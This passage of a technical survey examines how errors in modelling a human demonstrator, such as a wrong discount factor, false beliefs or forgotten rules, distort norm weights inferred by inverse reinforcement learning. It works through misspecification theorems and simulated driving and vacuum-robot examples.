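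The learner also underestimates the weight of norms whose violations last a long time, because most of the penalty lies in the future. In the vacuum robot's example, a mess that stays forever carries a penalty of 100 at γ = 0.99 but only 2.5 at γ = 0.6. Suppose the only way to get it cleaned is to interrupt someone for one step, which has a weight of 5. A demonstrator with γ = 0.6 leaves the mess. A learner that knows the weight of interrupting and assumes γ = 0.99 concludes that cleanliness has a weight of at most 0.05, when its actual weight is 1.

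Hyperbolic discounting gives a different prediction here because the sum 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … grows without limit. A demonstrator with k = 2 would interrupt if the mess were going to last more than about 3,100 steps. For most of their results, Skalse and Abate avoid infinite totals by assuming that every course of events ends after a limited number of steps.

Short-sighted behavior can be informative to a learner that knows how the person plans. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a far-sighted driver makes the same maneuver whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver starts to pass on the right only if they like speed. The short-sighted driver's behavior therefore reveals their preference. The errors above arise because the learner assumes the wrong discount.

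### Forced violations

*Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Mair and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the truck and sign example. It points out that a self-driving car can obey every rule within its planning horizon and still reach a point where it can't avoid breaking one. A car that plans 2 seconds ahead typically can't avoid a violation 2.1 seconds ahead, because by the time the violation enters its plans, there is too little time to react. Beside the truck, the car complies with the no-overtaking rule until it is close to the sign, and then has no room to return to the right lane.

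To fix this, they train a neural network to estimate how well the car will comply in the long run from any given position. A planner with a 2-second horizon then adds this estimate to its cost function. They trained and tested the method on 100 scenarios from drone recordings of German highways. The recordings contained no such signs, so they inserted one into each scenario.

In a scenario with the sign at 300 meters, a planner that checked only immediate compliance began to avoid the left lane at 250 meters. The network's estimates began to fall at about 230 meters, and earlier in the left lane than in the right, because a car in the left lane needs more time to move over. At its starting speed of 15 meters per second, the simulated car covers the extra 20 meters in a little over a second. Some of that gain may come from the network receiving the distance to the sign from 100 meters away,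 while the simpler planner detected the sign from 50. Huang and colleagues compared maps of these estimates but didn't report how many violations the method prevented.

A learner watching a human driver in this position may interpret the breach at the sign as a choice. In the last moments before the sign, every available maneuver breaks the rule, so the driver's behavior there gives no information about the rule's weight. The learner misreads the earlier moment when braking would still have helped, because it assumes the driver foresaw the breach and accepted it to avoid holding up the car behind. But the driver plans only three steps ahead and did not foresee the breach, so the choice was between a penalty of 1 for braking and a penalty of 0 for continuing.

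A learner can also go wrong at the end if it misjudges the physical situation. If it thinks there was still a gap to merge into, it treats staying left as a preference. This is the same error as with the shopper who never noticed the cheaper peanuts.

The driver's behavior in the last moments can still reveal something about other rules. Huang and colleagues rank keeping a safe distance above the no-overtaking rule. If the driver could squeeze in just ahead of the truck but instead passes the sign in the left lane, that is good evidence that the driver ranks them in the same order. Both violations are immediate, so short-sightedness doesn't distort the comparison.

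The driver's behavior may even seem contradictory to the learner. Suppose that two steps after carrying on, the driver could still get behind the truck by braking hard, which breaks a rule of weight 5. The sign is now three steps away, so the driver, who plans three steps ahead, sees it and brakes hard. With γ = 0.99, the learner infers that the major rule weighs at least 5.2, though it has just inferred that the rule weighs at most 1.05. No weight explains both choices, because a far-sighted driver who gave the major rule enough weight to justify braking hard would have braked gently earlier.

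### How far ahead people plan

Researchers have measured planning depth mostly in games and puzzles, where they know the rules and every available move. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), people played a version of tic-tac-toe on a 4-by-9 board, where four in a row wins. The researchers fitted a model that scores positions by simple features, searches ahead along the most promising lines, and sometimes overlooks a feature. The model fit individual players best with a planning depth of 4 to 6 moves.

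Planning depth increased with practice. It rose by about a quarter of a move per session among 30 people who played five sessions in the laboratory, and it also rose among 1,000 users of a mobile app. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move and planned less deeply when they had less time.

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much shallower planning in people playing a game for the first time. Its 302 participants played 1,808 matches of 40 unfamiliar board games and tic-tac-toe, and each person played any given game for only one round. A model that looks one step ahead predicted their 9,892 moves better than one that looks about five steps ahead or one that moves at random, and it was the best of the three in 37 of the 41 games. Late in a match, when fewer moves remained, models that looked further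 ahead predicted moves about as well.

Practice probably explains only part of the gap between one step and five, since five sessions added only about one move. The two groups also modeled players differently. The five-step model in the study of new games used a more sophisticated way of scoring positions, which may have fit beginners poorly at any depth. And van Opheusden and colleagues caution that a depth of 4 to 6 doesn't mean a player has a concrete plan for every move. Their model plans the later moves loosely and often keeps searching after it has settled on a choice. When they let it stop sooner, the estimated depth fell.

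People also adjust their planning depth to the problem. In *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* (Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues, 2025), 65 participants solved puzzles on their phones by tracing a path through a grid to collect all the gems without visiting any point twice. The 90 puzzles required planning between one and eight gems ahead. The researchers compared each person's path before their first backtrack with the paths of eight planners, one for each depth. The planner that matched people most often was the one with the minimum depth the puzzle required.

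That result is less clear for the deeper puzzles, where people behaved more randomly. When Eluchans and colleagues added random moves to their planners, a planner that adapted its depth to each puzzle fit people's behavior no better than one that always planned eight gems ahead. Their participants could also see the whole puzzle, had up to a minute to solve it and earned more points for finishing sooner. A driver beside a truck has much less time and may not realize that the situation calls for planning. *Approximate planning in spatial search* describes similar limits in other tasks, including a disk-stacking puzzle in which people make more unnecessary moves when the best solution requires deeper planning.

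None of these experiments involved driving or conflicts between social rules. Their planning depths also can't be compared directly with the horizon in Huang and colleagues' planner, because a move in a board game is a whole decision, while the planner divides 2 seconds into 20 time steps. A driver who thinks three decisions ahead may look much further than three of those steps. Still, the experiments give reason to doubt that one horizon fits every demonstrator, or even the same demonstrator on a familiar road and a new one.

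Short-sightedness also occurs alongside lapses of attention. The laboratory players in van Opheusden and colleagues' study gained 90 points on a standard rating scale over the five sessions. In their model, deeper planning accounts for 36 of these points and overlooking fewer features of the board accounts for 46. A learner watching inexperienced demonstrators may have to allow for both short-sightedness and inattention.

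### A planning error or part of the demonstrator's values?

A driver who didn't anticipate the sign made a mistake by their own standards. It is less clear that a driver made a mistake if they knew about the sign but gave the violation less weight because it came later. One could argue that this discounting is as much a part of the driver's values as the weights they give to norms, and that a learner should not correct it.

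Kasenberg and Scheutz call their own discounting debatable. They adopted it for a technical reason, to keep the total cost of an endless future finite. They also see drawbacks in the alternatives. A fixed horizon brings "similar short-sightedness", and minimizing the average cost per step over an endless future gives no weight to temporary violations.

Even a mild discount is hard to defend as a moral view over long periods. Suppose the vacuum robot must damage itself for one step now to prevent an otherwise certain injury 528 steps later. With their weights and γ = 0.99, the injury would count as 40,000 × 0.99⁵²⁸ ≈ 198, less than the 200 for the damage, so the robot would let it happen. If a step lasts a second, the injury is less than nine minutes away, and few people would say that this delay makes it matter 200 times less.

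People have good reason to give later violations less weight when those violations may never happen. If the driver thinks the truck has a 40% chance at each step of turning off and clearing the right lane, the chance of still being beside it at the sign is 0.6⁵, and the expected penalty is 0.78. This driver behaves exactly like the one with γ = 0.6 but doesn't consider later violations any less wrong. The apparent discount comes from the driver's belief about the truck, which may be correct.

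Experiments suggest that hyperbolic discounting comes at least partly from error. People who choose between sums of money at different times are typically very impatient over short delays and much less so over long ones. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025) found nearly the same pattern in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. The pattern was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or were unsure of their answers, and it grew when the researchers made the problems more complex. Impatience can't explain a pattern that appears without a delay, so difficulty with the calculation is the likelier cause. However, the experiments concerned money, and people may discount future rule violations differently. The experiments also don't show that people would weigh the present and the future equally if the calculation were easy.

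If the driver's short-sightedness is an error, a car that drives on their behalf should combine the weight of 10 with a discount factor near 1 and brake early. If it reflects the driver's values, the car should combine the same weight with the driver's own discount and carry on. The learner's inferred weight of 0.82 is wrong either way. When the sign is immediately ahead and braking can still prevent the breach, every driver in the table brakes, because a violation of weight 10 now is worse than one of weight 1. But a planner with a weight of 0.82 for the major rule drives past the sign in the left lane.

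## What theorems on misspecified reward learning imply for norm weights

In the example of the driver beside the truck, a wrong discount factor reverses a ranking. Several theorems describe more generally when a wrong demonstrator model leads to a wrong reward function. Most cover every possible reward function for an environment. Norm weights can express only a small share of these, so one has to check each theorem's conditions before applying it to norms.

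### Norm weights as a reward function

A reward function assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to every step that leads from state s to state s′ by way of action a. Changing the sign of the violation cost turns it into a reward:

R(s, a, s′) = −Σ over norms i of wᵢ × vᵢ(s, a, s′),

where vᵢ is 1 if the step breaks norm i and 0 if it doesn't.

For this to work, each state must also record how far every norm has progressed, as in the merged decision process of Kasenberg and Scheutz. Their automaton has a separate acceptance condition, which weights can't express. It rules out plans like that of a borrower who always intends to return a book "eventually". Such a borrower never breaks the norm at any particular step and so never incurs a penalty. The driving rules in the running examples don't need this condition, because any violation of them happens at an identifiable moment.

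A world with 100 states and 4 actions has 100 × 4 × 100 = 40,000 possible steps, and an unrestricted reward function can assign a different reward to each one. With two norms, there are only two weights to choose, and neither can be negative.

### What counts as robust

No learner can do without a demonstrator model, since the same behavior fits many combinations of goals and ways of planning, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) points out. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how wrong the model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. They treat a demonstrator model as a function f that turns a reward function into a policy. The demonstrator in fact follows another function, g. With unlimited data, the learner sees the policy g(R*), where R* is the true reward, and settles on a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*). The model f is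 robust to g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R′) = g(R*), the rewards R′ and R* are equivalent.
2. The model f can produce every policy that g can produce, so the learner always finds an explanation.
3. The learner would find an equivalent reward if f were correct.
4. The functions f and g differ.

Skalse and Abate use two kinds of equivalence between reward functions. Two reward functions are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in the stricter sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

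Either kind holds only for a particular environment. The driver who forgets the clearance rule in 30% of encounters appears to have weights of 2.6 for clearance and 2 for the line, instead of 4 and 2. On the narrow road, crossing the line has the lower penalty under both pairs of weights. If a close pass takes two steps and crossing takes three, crossing still has the lower penalty under the true weights (6, against 8 for the close pass), but the close pass has the lower penalty under the inferred weights (5.2, against 6 for crossing).

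### Which errors the usual models tolerate

A learner that assumes perfect planning tolerates no misspecification. It assumes that every action it observes is optimal, so it infers a reward under which even the demonstrator's mistakes are optimal. The attentive driver crosses the line in 88% of encounters and squeezes past in 12%, so this learner concludes that the two maneuvers are equally good and that the two norms have equal weight.

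The choice formula, called the Boltzmann model in this literature, is more robust. Skalse and Abate prove that it preserves the optimal policies exactly when the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often. How much more often doesn't matter, and neither does the reason for the mistakes. This agrees with the calculation for the forgetful driver. The inferred ranking on the narrow road reversed once the driver forgot the clearance rule in more than half of encounters, because squeezing past then became their most frequent choice.

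A learner can correctly infer which action is best and still get the priorities wrong. Suppose the driver can also wait behind the cyclist, which breaks a rule of weight 3 against holding up traffic. If the driver crosses in 60% of encounters, squeezes past in 25% and waits in 15%, they take the best action most often, so the learner correctly infers that crossing is best. But it also infers that the rule against holding up traffic weighs 0.5 more than clearance, when it actually weighs 1 less.

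Under the stricter kind of equivalence, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong choice precision β, an error that doesn't change the ratios of the weights. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to rewards that a learner applies in new environments, and shows that the loss from a wrong β grows with the square of the mismatch. That analysis does not cover a demonstrator who never makes mistakes.

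Skalse and Abate find the same pattern for a third common model, maximum causal entropy, in which the demonstrator balances reward against keeping their behavior as random as possible. This model suits people who allow for their own mistakes, such as a traveler who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with tight connections. Under the stricter equivalence, the only error it tolerates is a wrong value for the strength of the preference for randomness.

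### What two weights can't fit

Restricting the reward function can affect the positive results as well as the negative ones. Skalse and Abate describe their findings as largely unaffected by such restrictions, but with norm weights the second condition in their definition often fails. An unrestricted reward function can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability, but one with only two weights usually can't, and the learner then has to use the closest fit.

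The driver in the next table has weights of 4 and 2 and chooses the better maneuver more than half the time on every road. The learner sees the same number of encounters on each road and finds the weights that make the driver's choices most likely.

| Steps across the line / steps too close | Better maneuver | Driver chooses it | Fitted model chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | Cross (2 against 4) | 55% | 67% |
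| 3 / 1 | Squeeze past (4 against 6) | 95% | 91% |
| 3 / 2 | Cross (6 against 8) | 55% | 47% |

The fitted weights are about 2.2 for clearance and 1.5 for the line. On the last road, they give squeezing past a slightly lower penalty (4.4 against 4.5), so a planner that uses them picks the worse maneuver. An unrestricted learner could get all three choices right by giving each maneuver on each road its own reward, but it would learn nothing about a fourth road.

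The unrestricted learner's perfect fit does not reveal whether the inferred reward is the person's own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the demonstrator model is wrong, the inferred reward is still well defined but may differ from the person's own.

### Why discount factors and probabilities matter so much

Skalse and Abate also prove that none of the three usual models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the weaker kind of equivalence. They use small examples to explain why in their follow-up paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

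In the example for discounting, an agent can go from a starting point to its destination directly or through a stopover. Suppose we change any reward function by raising the reward for reaching the stopover by γx and lowering the reward for the next step by x. An agent with discount factor γ behaves as before, because it discounts the later change by γ and the two changes cancel. A learner watching this agent can't distinguish the two reward functions.

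They do differ for anyone with another discount factor. At γ = 0.99 and x = 1,000, the changes are +990 and, one step later, −1,000. The later change is discounted to −990, so the two cancel. At γ = 0.98, it is discounted to −980, so the stopover gains 10. Because x has no upper limit, even a tiny difference between the discount factors can outweigh everything else in the reward function. Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this way of shifting reward through time and called it potential shaping.

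The example for probabilities instead moves reward between possible outcomes. If an action leads to one of two places with equal probability, adding 1,000 to the reward for one and subtracting 1,000 from the other leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. If the true probabilities are 51% and 49%, the expected reward changes by 20. Skalse and Abate also describe two reward functions that are indistinguishable on a grid with a slippery floor, although on a floor that isn't slippery, one rewards moving right and the other moving left.

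### Does the restriction to norm weights help?

Norm weights leave less freedom to shift reward around. If crossing a solid line has a weight of 2, it has that weight at every step, whatever else happens. Skalse and Abate warn that their negative results might not hold for restricted rewards, for example reward functions that are zero except for a single step. In that case the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, so using the wrong one does no harm.

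The problem returns with just two norms if they are at stake at different times. When the learner assumed a discount factor of 0.99 for the driver, whose actual factor was 0.6, it inferred a weight of 0.82 for the major rule instead of 10. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best choice is to carry on under the inferred weight but to brake under the true weight. The optimal policies differ, so the model isn't robust.

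Even a much smaller error can change the best choice. Suppose the minor rule weighs 9.3 instead of 1 and the driver's discount factor is 0.98. A learner that is given the minor weight but assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers a major weight of 9.5 instead of 10. A major violation five steps ahead then counts as 9.04, less than the 9.3 for a minor violation now, so carrying on looks better than braking. With the true weight it would count as 9.51, and braking would be better. This can happen however close the two discount factors are, because some pair of weights lies near enough to the boundary. But the resulting mistake is also small, adding only 0.21 to the discounted weight of the violations in this example.

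The errors grow when the learner has to infer both weights. Suppose it watches encounters where the sign is immediately ahead and others where it is five steps away. Its only evidence for separating the two weights is how much the driver's preference weakens with the delay. At an assumed γ of 0.99, the preference should hardly weaken at all, so the learner needs very large weights to explain even a modest change. It multiplies the major rule's weight by

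(1 − γ*⁵) / (1 − 0.99⁵),

where γ* is the driver's discount factor, and raises the minor rule's weight by the same amount as the major one's.

| Driver's discount factor | Inferred major weight (true value 10) | Inferred minor weight (true value 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.989 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.98 | 19.6 | 10.6 |
| 0.6 | 188 | 179 |

An error of 0.001 in the discount factor doubles the minor rule's weight. The ranking stays the same, but a driver who considers one rule ten times as important as the other can appear to consider them nearly equal. If a planner combined the two results, the minor rule would also seem to outweigh clearance, which has a weight of 4. These figures assume unlimited data. When the sign is immediately ahead, the driver brakes 99.99% of the time, and a learner would need many thousands of encounters to measure that rate accurately.

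Restricting the reward to norm weights therefore reduces the sensitivity to the discount factor but doesn't eliminate it. In the table, the error shrinks toward zero as the driver's discount factor approaches the assumed one, which isn't guaranteed for unrestricted rewards.

The same is true of probabilities, where the error depends on the ratio of the believed probability to the assumed one. If the demonstrator puts the chance of someone walking in on the broken glass at 0.12 and the learner assumes 0.125, the weight is only 4% too low. For rare events, such as a close pass that touches the cyclist, a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point can still be large in proportion.

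### How fast the error grows

An equivalence standard classes an inferred reward as either right or wrong, however small the error. Skalse and Abate (2024) therefore measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, called STARC. To compute it, one removes from each reward everything that doesn't affect how policies rank, including potential shaping, then scales both to the same length and halves the distance between them. Two rewards at distance 0 rank all policies in the same order, and two at distance 1 rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are near 0.5, which means they are practically unrelated. Using one reward in place of another is safe in the worst case if and only if their distance is small.

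A model is "ε-robust" to a given misspecification if the inferred reward is never farther than ε from the true one. The Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models are ε-robust exactly when the demonstrator acts as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. The forgetful driver meets this condition on the narrow road, where they act like an attentive driver with a lower clearance weight.

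*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), an extended version of the work, corrects a constant in this result. In the earlier 2024 paper, the reward could move by about ε times its size. The corrected figure is about 2ε, because the STARC distance is half the gap between the scaled rewards. The correction does not affect the negative results.

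The strongest of these theorems concern the discount factor and the transition probabilities. If the learner has either of them even slightly wrong, the usual models aren't ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, so in the worst case the inferred reward can be practically unrelated to the true one. The proofs require that the learner consider every possible reward function. For discounting, they also require that the agent's actions affect what happens next, which is true in nearly every interesting environment. As the previous table shows, norm weights don't meet the first requirement, and the conclusion can fail for them.

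Skalse and Abate prove another result about small disturbances of any kind. Suppose the demonstrator's policy always stays within some small distance δ of what the learner's model predicts. The inferred reward is guaranteed to stay close to the true one only if very different rewards always lead to policies more than δ apart. If the learner allows every reward function of some fixed size, no model whose predictions change smoothly with the reward meets this condition. The simplest counterexample is a tiny reward and its opposite. Both lead to nearly random behavior, so a slight disturbance can make the learner mistake one for the other. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't help, because at any size there are very different rewards that lead to nearly the same policy.

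This theorem doesn't cover norm weights either, because they can't represent both a reward and its opposite everywhere. But its conclusion still holds on the narrow road alone. A driver with weights of 2.01 for clearance and 2 for the line crosses the line in 50.25% of encounters, and a driver with the weights swapped crosses in 49.75%. Their behavior is almost identical, but they rank the maneuvers in opposite orders, so the distance between their rewards is 1.

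Better data can remove this problem. Suppose each weight has known upper and lower limits, every allowed set of weights makes some policies better than others, and the observed conflicts are varied enough to reveal how the weights rank all policies. Then weights that lead to very different rankings can't produce arbitrarily similar behavior, and a small enough disturbance causes only a small error. How small it must be depends on the limits and the conflicts, and the threshold could be too low to be useful in practice.

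### A bound on the error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion, but they start with a negative result. For any environment with continuous actions and any dataset, they construct a demonstrator who is almost indistinguishable from the learner's model but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong.

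The construction relies on a very narrow range of actions having little effect on the overall distribution. In one example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and their reward favors either high or low numbers. This person favors low numbers but greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the person's policy stays close to what the learner expects. The learner sees only the number 1 and infers that the person favors high numbers.

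A driver's distance from a cyclist is continuous, so such a demonstrator could exist in traffic. But the quirk has to affect exactly the actions in the dataset, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. The construction doesn't work for a choice between two maneuvers, because neither is a negligible part of the driver's behavior.

Their main result limits the average error. They measure how wrong the demonstrator model is by a divergence D. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between how likely the demonstrator is to take an action and how likely the model considers it, given the true weights. The unit is the nat. If the model is exactly right, D is zero, and if it considers every observed action half as likely as it was, D is 0.69 nats. Under certain conditions,

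expected squared error of the weights ≤ (2/c) × D.

The number c measures how sharply the fit to the data worsens as the weights move away from their best values. The result requires c to be above zero, a condition called strong log-concavity. Under this condition, improving the demonstrator model lowers the upper bound on the error proportionally.

With unlimited data, the learner picks the weights that make the observed choices most likely. If fit is measured by the average log-probability of a choice, the true weights fit worse than a perfect model by exactly D. No weights can fit better than a perfect model, so the inferred weights fit better than the true ones by at most D. Moving a distance d from the inferred weights worsens the fit by at least (c/2) × d². The true weights are therefore at most √(2D/c) from the inferred ones.

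Hong and colleagues assume that both the demonstrator's policy and the learner's model are log-concave. With unlimited data, the argument above requires this only of the model. The difference matters for norms because a forgetful driver's policy isn't log-concave. However low the clearance weight, such a driver still crosses at least as often as their lapses alone would cause.

### When norm weights meet the condition

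For a choice that takes a single step, the violation cost is a weighted sum, and the choice formula is always log-concave in the weights, though it may be flat in some directions. On the narrow road, adding 1 to both weights changes nothing, so c is zero and the bound does not limit the error. Hong and colleagues state their condition for each state and action separately, and a problem with two norms and two maneuvers can never meet it. But their proof uses only the average over the whole dataset, so a dataset with varied conflicts is enough.

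Suppose half of the encounters are on the narrow road and the other half are with a longer group, where crossing takes two steps. Near the true weights of 4 and 2, c is then about 0.009. A driver who forgets the clearance rule in 10% of encounters has a D of 0.014 nats, so the bound gives a meaningful limit of about 3.1 on the squared error. The learner infers weights of 3.0 and 1.6, a squared error of 1.1.

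Calculating c requires a rough range for the weights. If they could be anywhere between 0 and 10, the learner has to allow for drivers who almost never deviate from one maneuver. Such drivers' choices reveal little about their exact weights, so c falls to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The factor 2/c is then about 4 billion, which makes the limit on the error useless even for a nearly perfect model.

Planning several steps ahead can break log-concavity. Suppose a driver can take a narrow road, where they must pass a cyclist, or a detour that makes them late, which breaks a rule of weight 4. A driver who plans ahead expects to break whichever of the clearance and line rules has the lower weight, so the penalty for the narrow road is the smaller of those two weights.

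| Clearance weight | Line weight | Cost of the narrow road | Takes the narrow road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 88% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 27% |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 88% |

Log-concavity would require the middle row's probability to be at least as high as those of the other two. A learner that sees only the choice of route finds two explanations that fit equally well and rank the rules in opposite orders. If it also sees how the driver passes the cyclist, it can tell which explanation is right. Hong and colleagues give a similar counterexample, a small grid in which going up is best when the unknown reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

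### The discount bound in numbers

Hong and colleagues also derive limits on D for particular biases. For a wrong discount factor,

D ≤ 2 × |A| × R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃) × (1 − γ*)),

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, γ̃ is the discount factor that the learner assumes and γ* is the demonstrator's. With 4 actions, a maximum reward of 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.9, the limit is

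2 × 4 × 1 × 0.09 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 720 nats.

This bound guarantees nothing, because D can never exceed 201 nats whatever the demonstrator does. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the values of two actions differ by at most 200 in the learner's model, so the model never gives an action a probability below about e⁻²⁰¹. Near γ = 0.99, the formula guarantees that D is below 0.1 nats only if the two discount factors agree to within about one millionth.

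The true divergence can be far below the limit. For the driver beside the truck, who has two options and a largest weight of 10, the formula with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.6 gives 3,900 nats, but the actual divergence is about 4. That is still a serious mismatch. With the true weights, the learner's model predicts that the driver carries on once in 5,000 encounters, but the driver does so in more than half of them.

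The limit for wrong beliefs about probabilities is just as loose, because it has (1 − γ)² in the denominator. Suppose one close pass in 1,000 would touch the cyclist, but the driver thinks only one in 10,000 would. With the same 4 actions and γ = 0.99, the limit is 144 nats.

### Why the two lines of work don't contradict each other

Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Hong and colleagues conclude that better models of people lead to better inferences, and report experiments in which the error shrinks as the model improves. Both sets of theorems are correct, and they are compatible because they concern different quantities under different conditions.

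Much of the difference comes from the number c. When rewards are unrestricted, adding any amount of potential shaping doesn't change the behavior the learner predicts. The fit is therefore flat in that direction and c is zero, so Hong and colleagues' bound doesn't limit the error. Skalse and Abate's examples use these flat directions. Hong and colleagues exclude them by assuming that only one set of parameters fits the data best, an assumption they call "rather strong".

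They also measure errors differently. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between parameters, which is very small between weights of 2.01 and 2 and weights of 2 and 2.01. The STARC distance between the same two pairs is as large as possible on the narrow road. A learner can therefore satisfy the bound with a tiny parameter error and still rank the two maneuvers in the wrong order.

Skalse and Abate consider the worst case over all reward functions, so a single counterexample is enough to make a model fail. They acknowledge that an inference that fails their test could still be accurate for most rewards. Hong and colleagues instead average over datasets for one true reward.

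Skalse and Abate raise three objections to the earlier paper: real data rarely single out one reward function, log-concavity is an opaque condition, and the distance between parameters is a poor measure of how similar two rewards are. The first two objections are much weaker for norm weights, because one can check whether the conflicts are varied enough and can calculate c. The third still applies. An error of 3 would be trivial for the vacuum robot's weight of 40,000, but it is enough to reverse the order of weights of 4 and 2.

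### The four mismatches

The perfect-planning model is not robust to any of the four mismatches between the demonstrator and the learner's model. The next table applies the other results to the running examples. Its last column gives either the divergence D or the resulting limit on the error.

| Mismatch | Does the demonstrator still take the best action most often? | Do the theorems on discounting and probabilities apply? | Bound on the average error |
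|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored rules | Yes on the narrow road, if they forget in less than half of encounters | No | Informative for rare lapses (squared error at most 3.1, actually 1.1) |
| Missing or misworded rules | Not by the listed rules, if the hidden rule changes the choice | No | Very loose on busy roads (error at most 53, actually 3) |
| Different beliefs | Not if the belief changes the choice | Yes, but for norm weights the error depends on the ratio of the probabilities | No useful limit for the broken glass (D is about 4,800 nats) |
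| Short-sightedness | Not if the delay changes the choice | Yes, but for norm weights the error shrinks with the mismatch | No useful limit for the truck (D is about 4 nats) |

A demonstrator who overlooks the best option is one whose beliefs change the choice. The person who vacuumed up the glass because they didn't think of warning anyone may make the same choice every time, in which case the Boltzmann model has no guarantee.

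The theorems don't fully cover hyperbolic discounting. Skalse and Abate have worked out which rewards a learner can tell apart when it knows that the demonstrator discounts hyperbolically, but in the extended version of their work on misspecification, they leave open how robust such models are. The simple case of a delayed violation doesn't depend on the answer, because the learner's error there follows directly from how much the driver discounts a violation five steps away.

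Missing rules are the hardest case for these theorems. On busy roads, the driver with a hidden rule against making others brake appears to have a line weight of 5 instead of 2. The 53 in the table comes from encounters in which crossing takes one or two steps. Because this driver almost never crosses when crossing takes two, the data provide little information about the exact weights, and c is only about 0.0006.

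Skalse and Abate's definition doesn't cover this learner if the hidden rule counts as part of the driver's true reward. They assume that the learner considers the true reward, but no combination of clearance and line weights includes a rule about braking. They suggest restricting the reward function to avoid the worst errors, but add that one would have to make sure the restricted set still contains the true reward. A designer of norm lists faces the same difficulty. A longer list is more likely to contain the rules the driver follows, but each additional weight gives the learner another way to mistake a wrong discount factor or a false belief for a priority.

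## How large the errors are in experiments

Theorems can limit how wrong an inferred reward might be, but they don't show how wrong it usually is. To measure that, an experimenter has to know the demonstrator's true reward. Chan and colleagues therefore simulated the demonstrators in their unusually broad set of tests in 2021. Real people can't adopt a single bias on request, and nobody can look up their true rewards. Inferring those rewards from what people do or say would require the kind of assumption that the experiment is meant to test.

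### Mistaking a bias for random error

The main test used 20 randomly generated decision problems with ten states and two actions. Three of the states paid a reward, each with four possible values, giving 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. A simulated demonstrator acted according to one of these functions for up to 30 steps, and the learner calculated the exact probability of every candidate. Any error therefore came from the demonstrator's behavior or the learner's model of it, not from approximation.

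Each demonstrator had one of eight imperfections. Three were forms of short-sightedness, and two were false beliefs, such as expecting good outcomes too often. One was a tendency to make random mistakes, and the other two distorted how the demonstrator valued rewards.

Chan and colleagues scored the learner by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the true reward. A learner that is certain of the right answer scores 0, and one that learns nothing and considers all 64 candidates equally likely scores ln 64, or about 4.16. The score has no upper limit, because a learner can become almost certain of a wrong answer.

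When the learner treated biased demonstrators as merely noisy, using the choice formula with β = 10, it could score worse than if it had ignored their behavior. Using the wrong model mattered far more than which bias the demonstrator had.

Learning can do harm, as in the case of the driver beside the truck. Suppose the learner initially considers weights of 1 and 10 equally likely for the major rule, which gives a log loss of 0.69. The true weight is 10, but this driver has a discount factor of 0.6 and carries on 56% of the time. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 expects a driver with a weight of 10 to carry on only once in 5,000 encounters. After seeing the driver carry on once, the learner lowers the probability of the true weight from 50% to 0.04%, and its log loss rises to 7.8.

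The learner could avoid this with an inexact model. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias with the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed random error. Assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness was also better than assuming none, for instance when the learner assumed a low discount factor for a demonstrator who planned a fixed number of steps ahead.

These results show how much a learner could gain under ideal conditions. Chan and colleagues mention an earlier method by Shah and colleagues that used neural networks to model people's biases and helped very little.

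### Why short-sighted behavior can reveal more

Seven of the eight imperfections had at least one strength at which the demonstrator taught the learner more than a perfect planner did, if the learner knew about the imperfection. Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in a small gridworld and in a simulated driving task.

In the driving task, a car tries to merge into the right lane, which has two slower cars in it. The four candidate rewards differ only in the weight the driver gives to keeping up speed. A learner that identified the right one would gain ln 4 = 1.386. The table shows how much the learner gained from drivers who planned three, five or seven steps ahead. The last two columns come from a second method, which estimated all of the driver's weights together.

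| Planning horizon | Information gain | Similarity of inferred to true weights | Return from using the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

With a horizon of seven, the driver merged between the two cars whatever the weight on speed. With a horizon of three or five, a driver with a high enough weight on speed went off the road to overtake the car in front, and the others merged. The gains match this behavior. If two of the four weights lead to overtaking, seeing the maneuver rules out half the candidates, for a gain of ln 2 = 0.693. If only one does, the average gain is 0.562.

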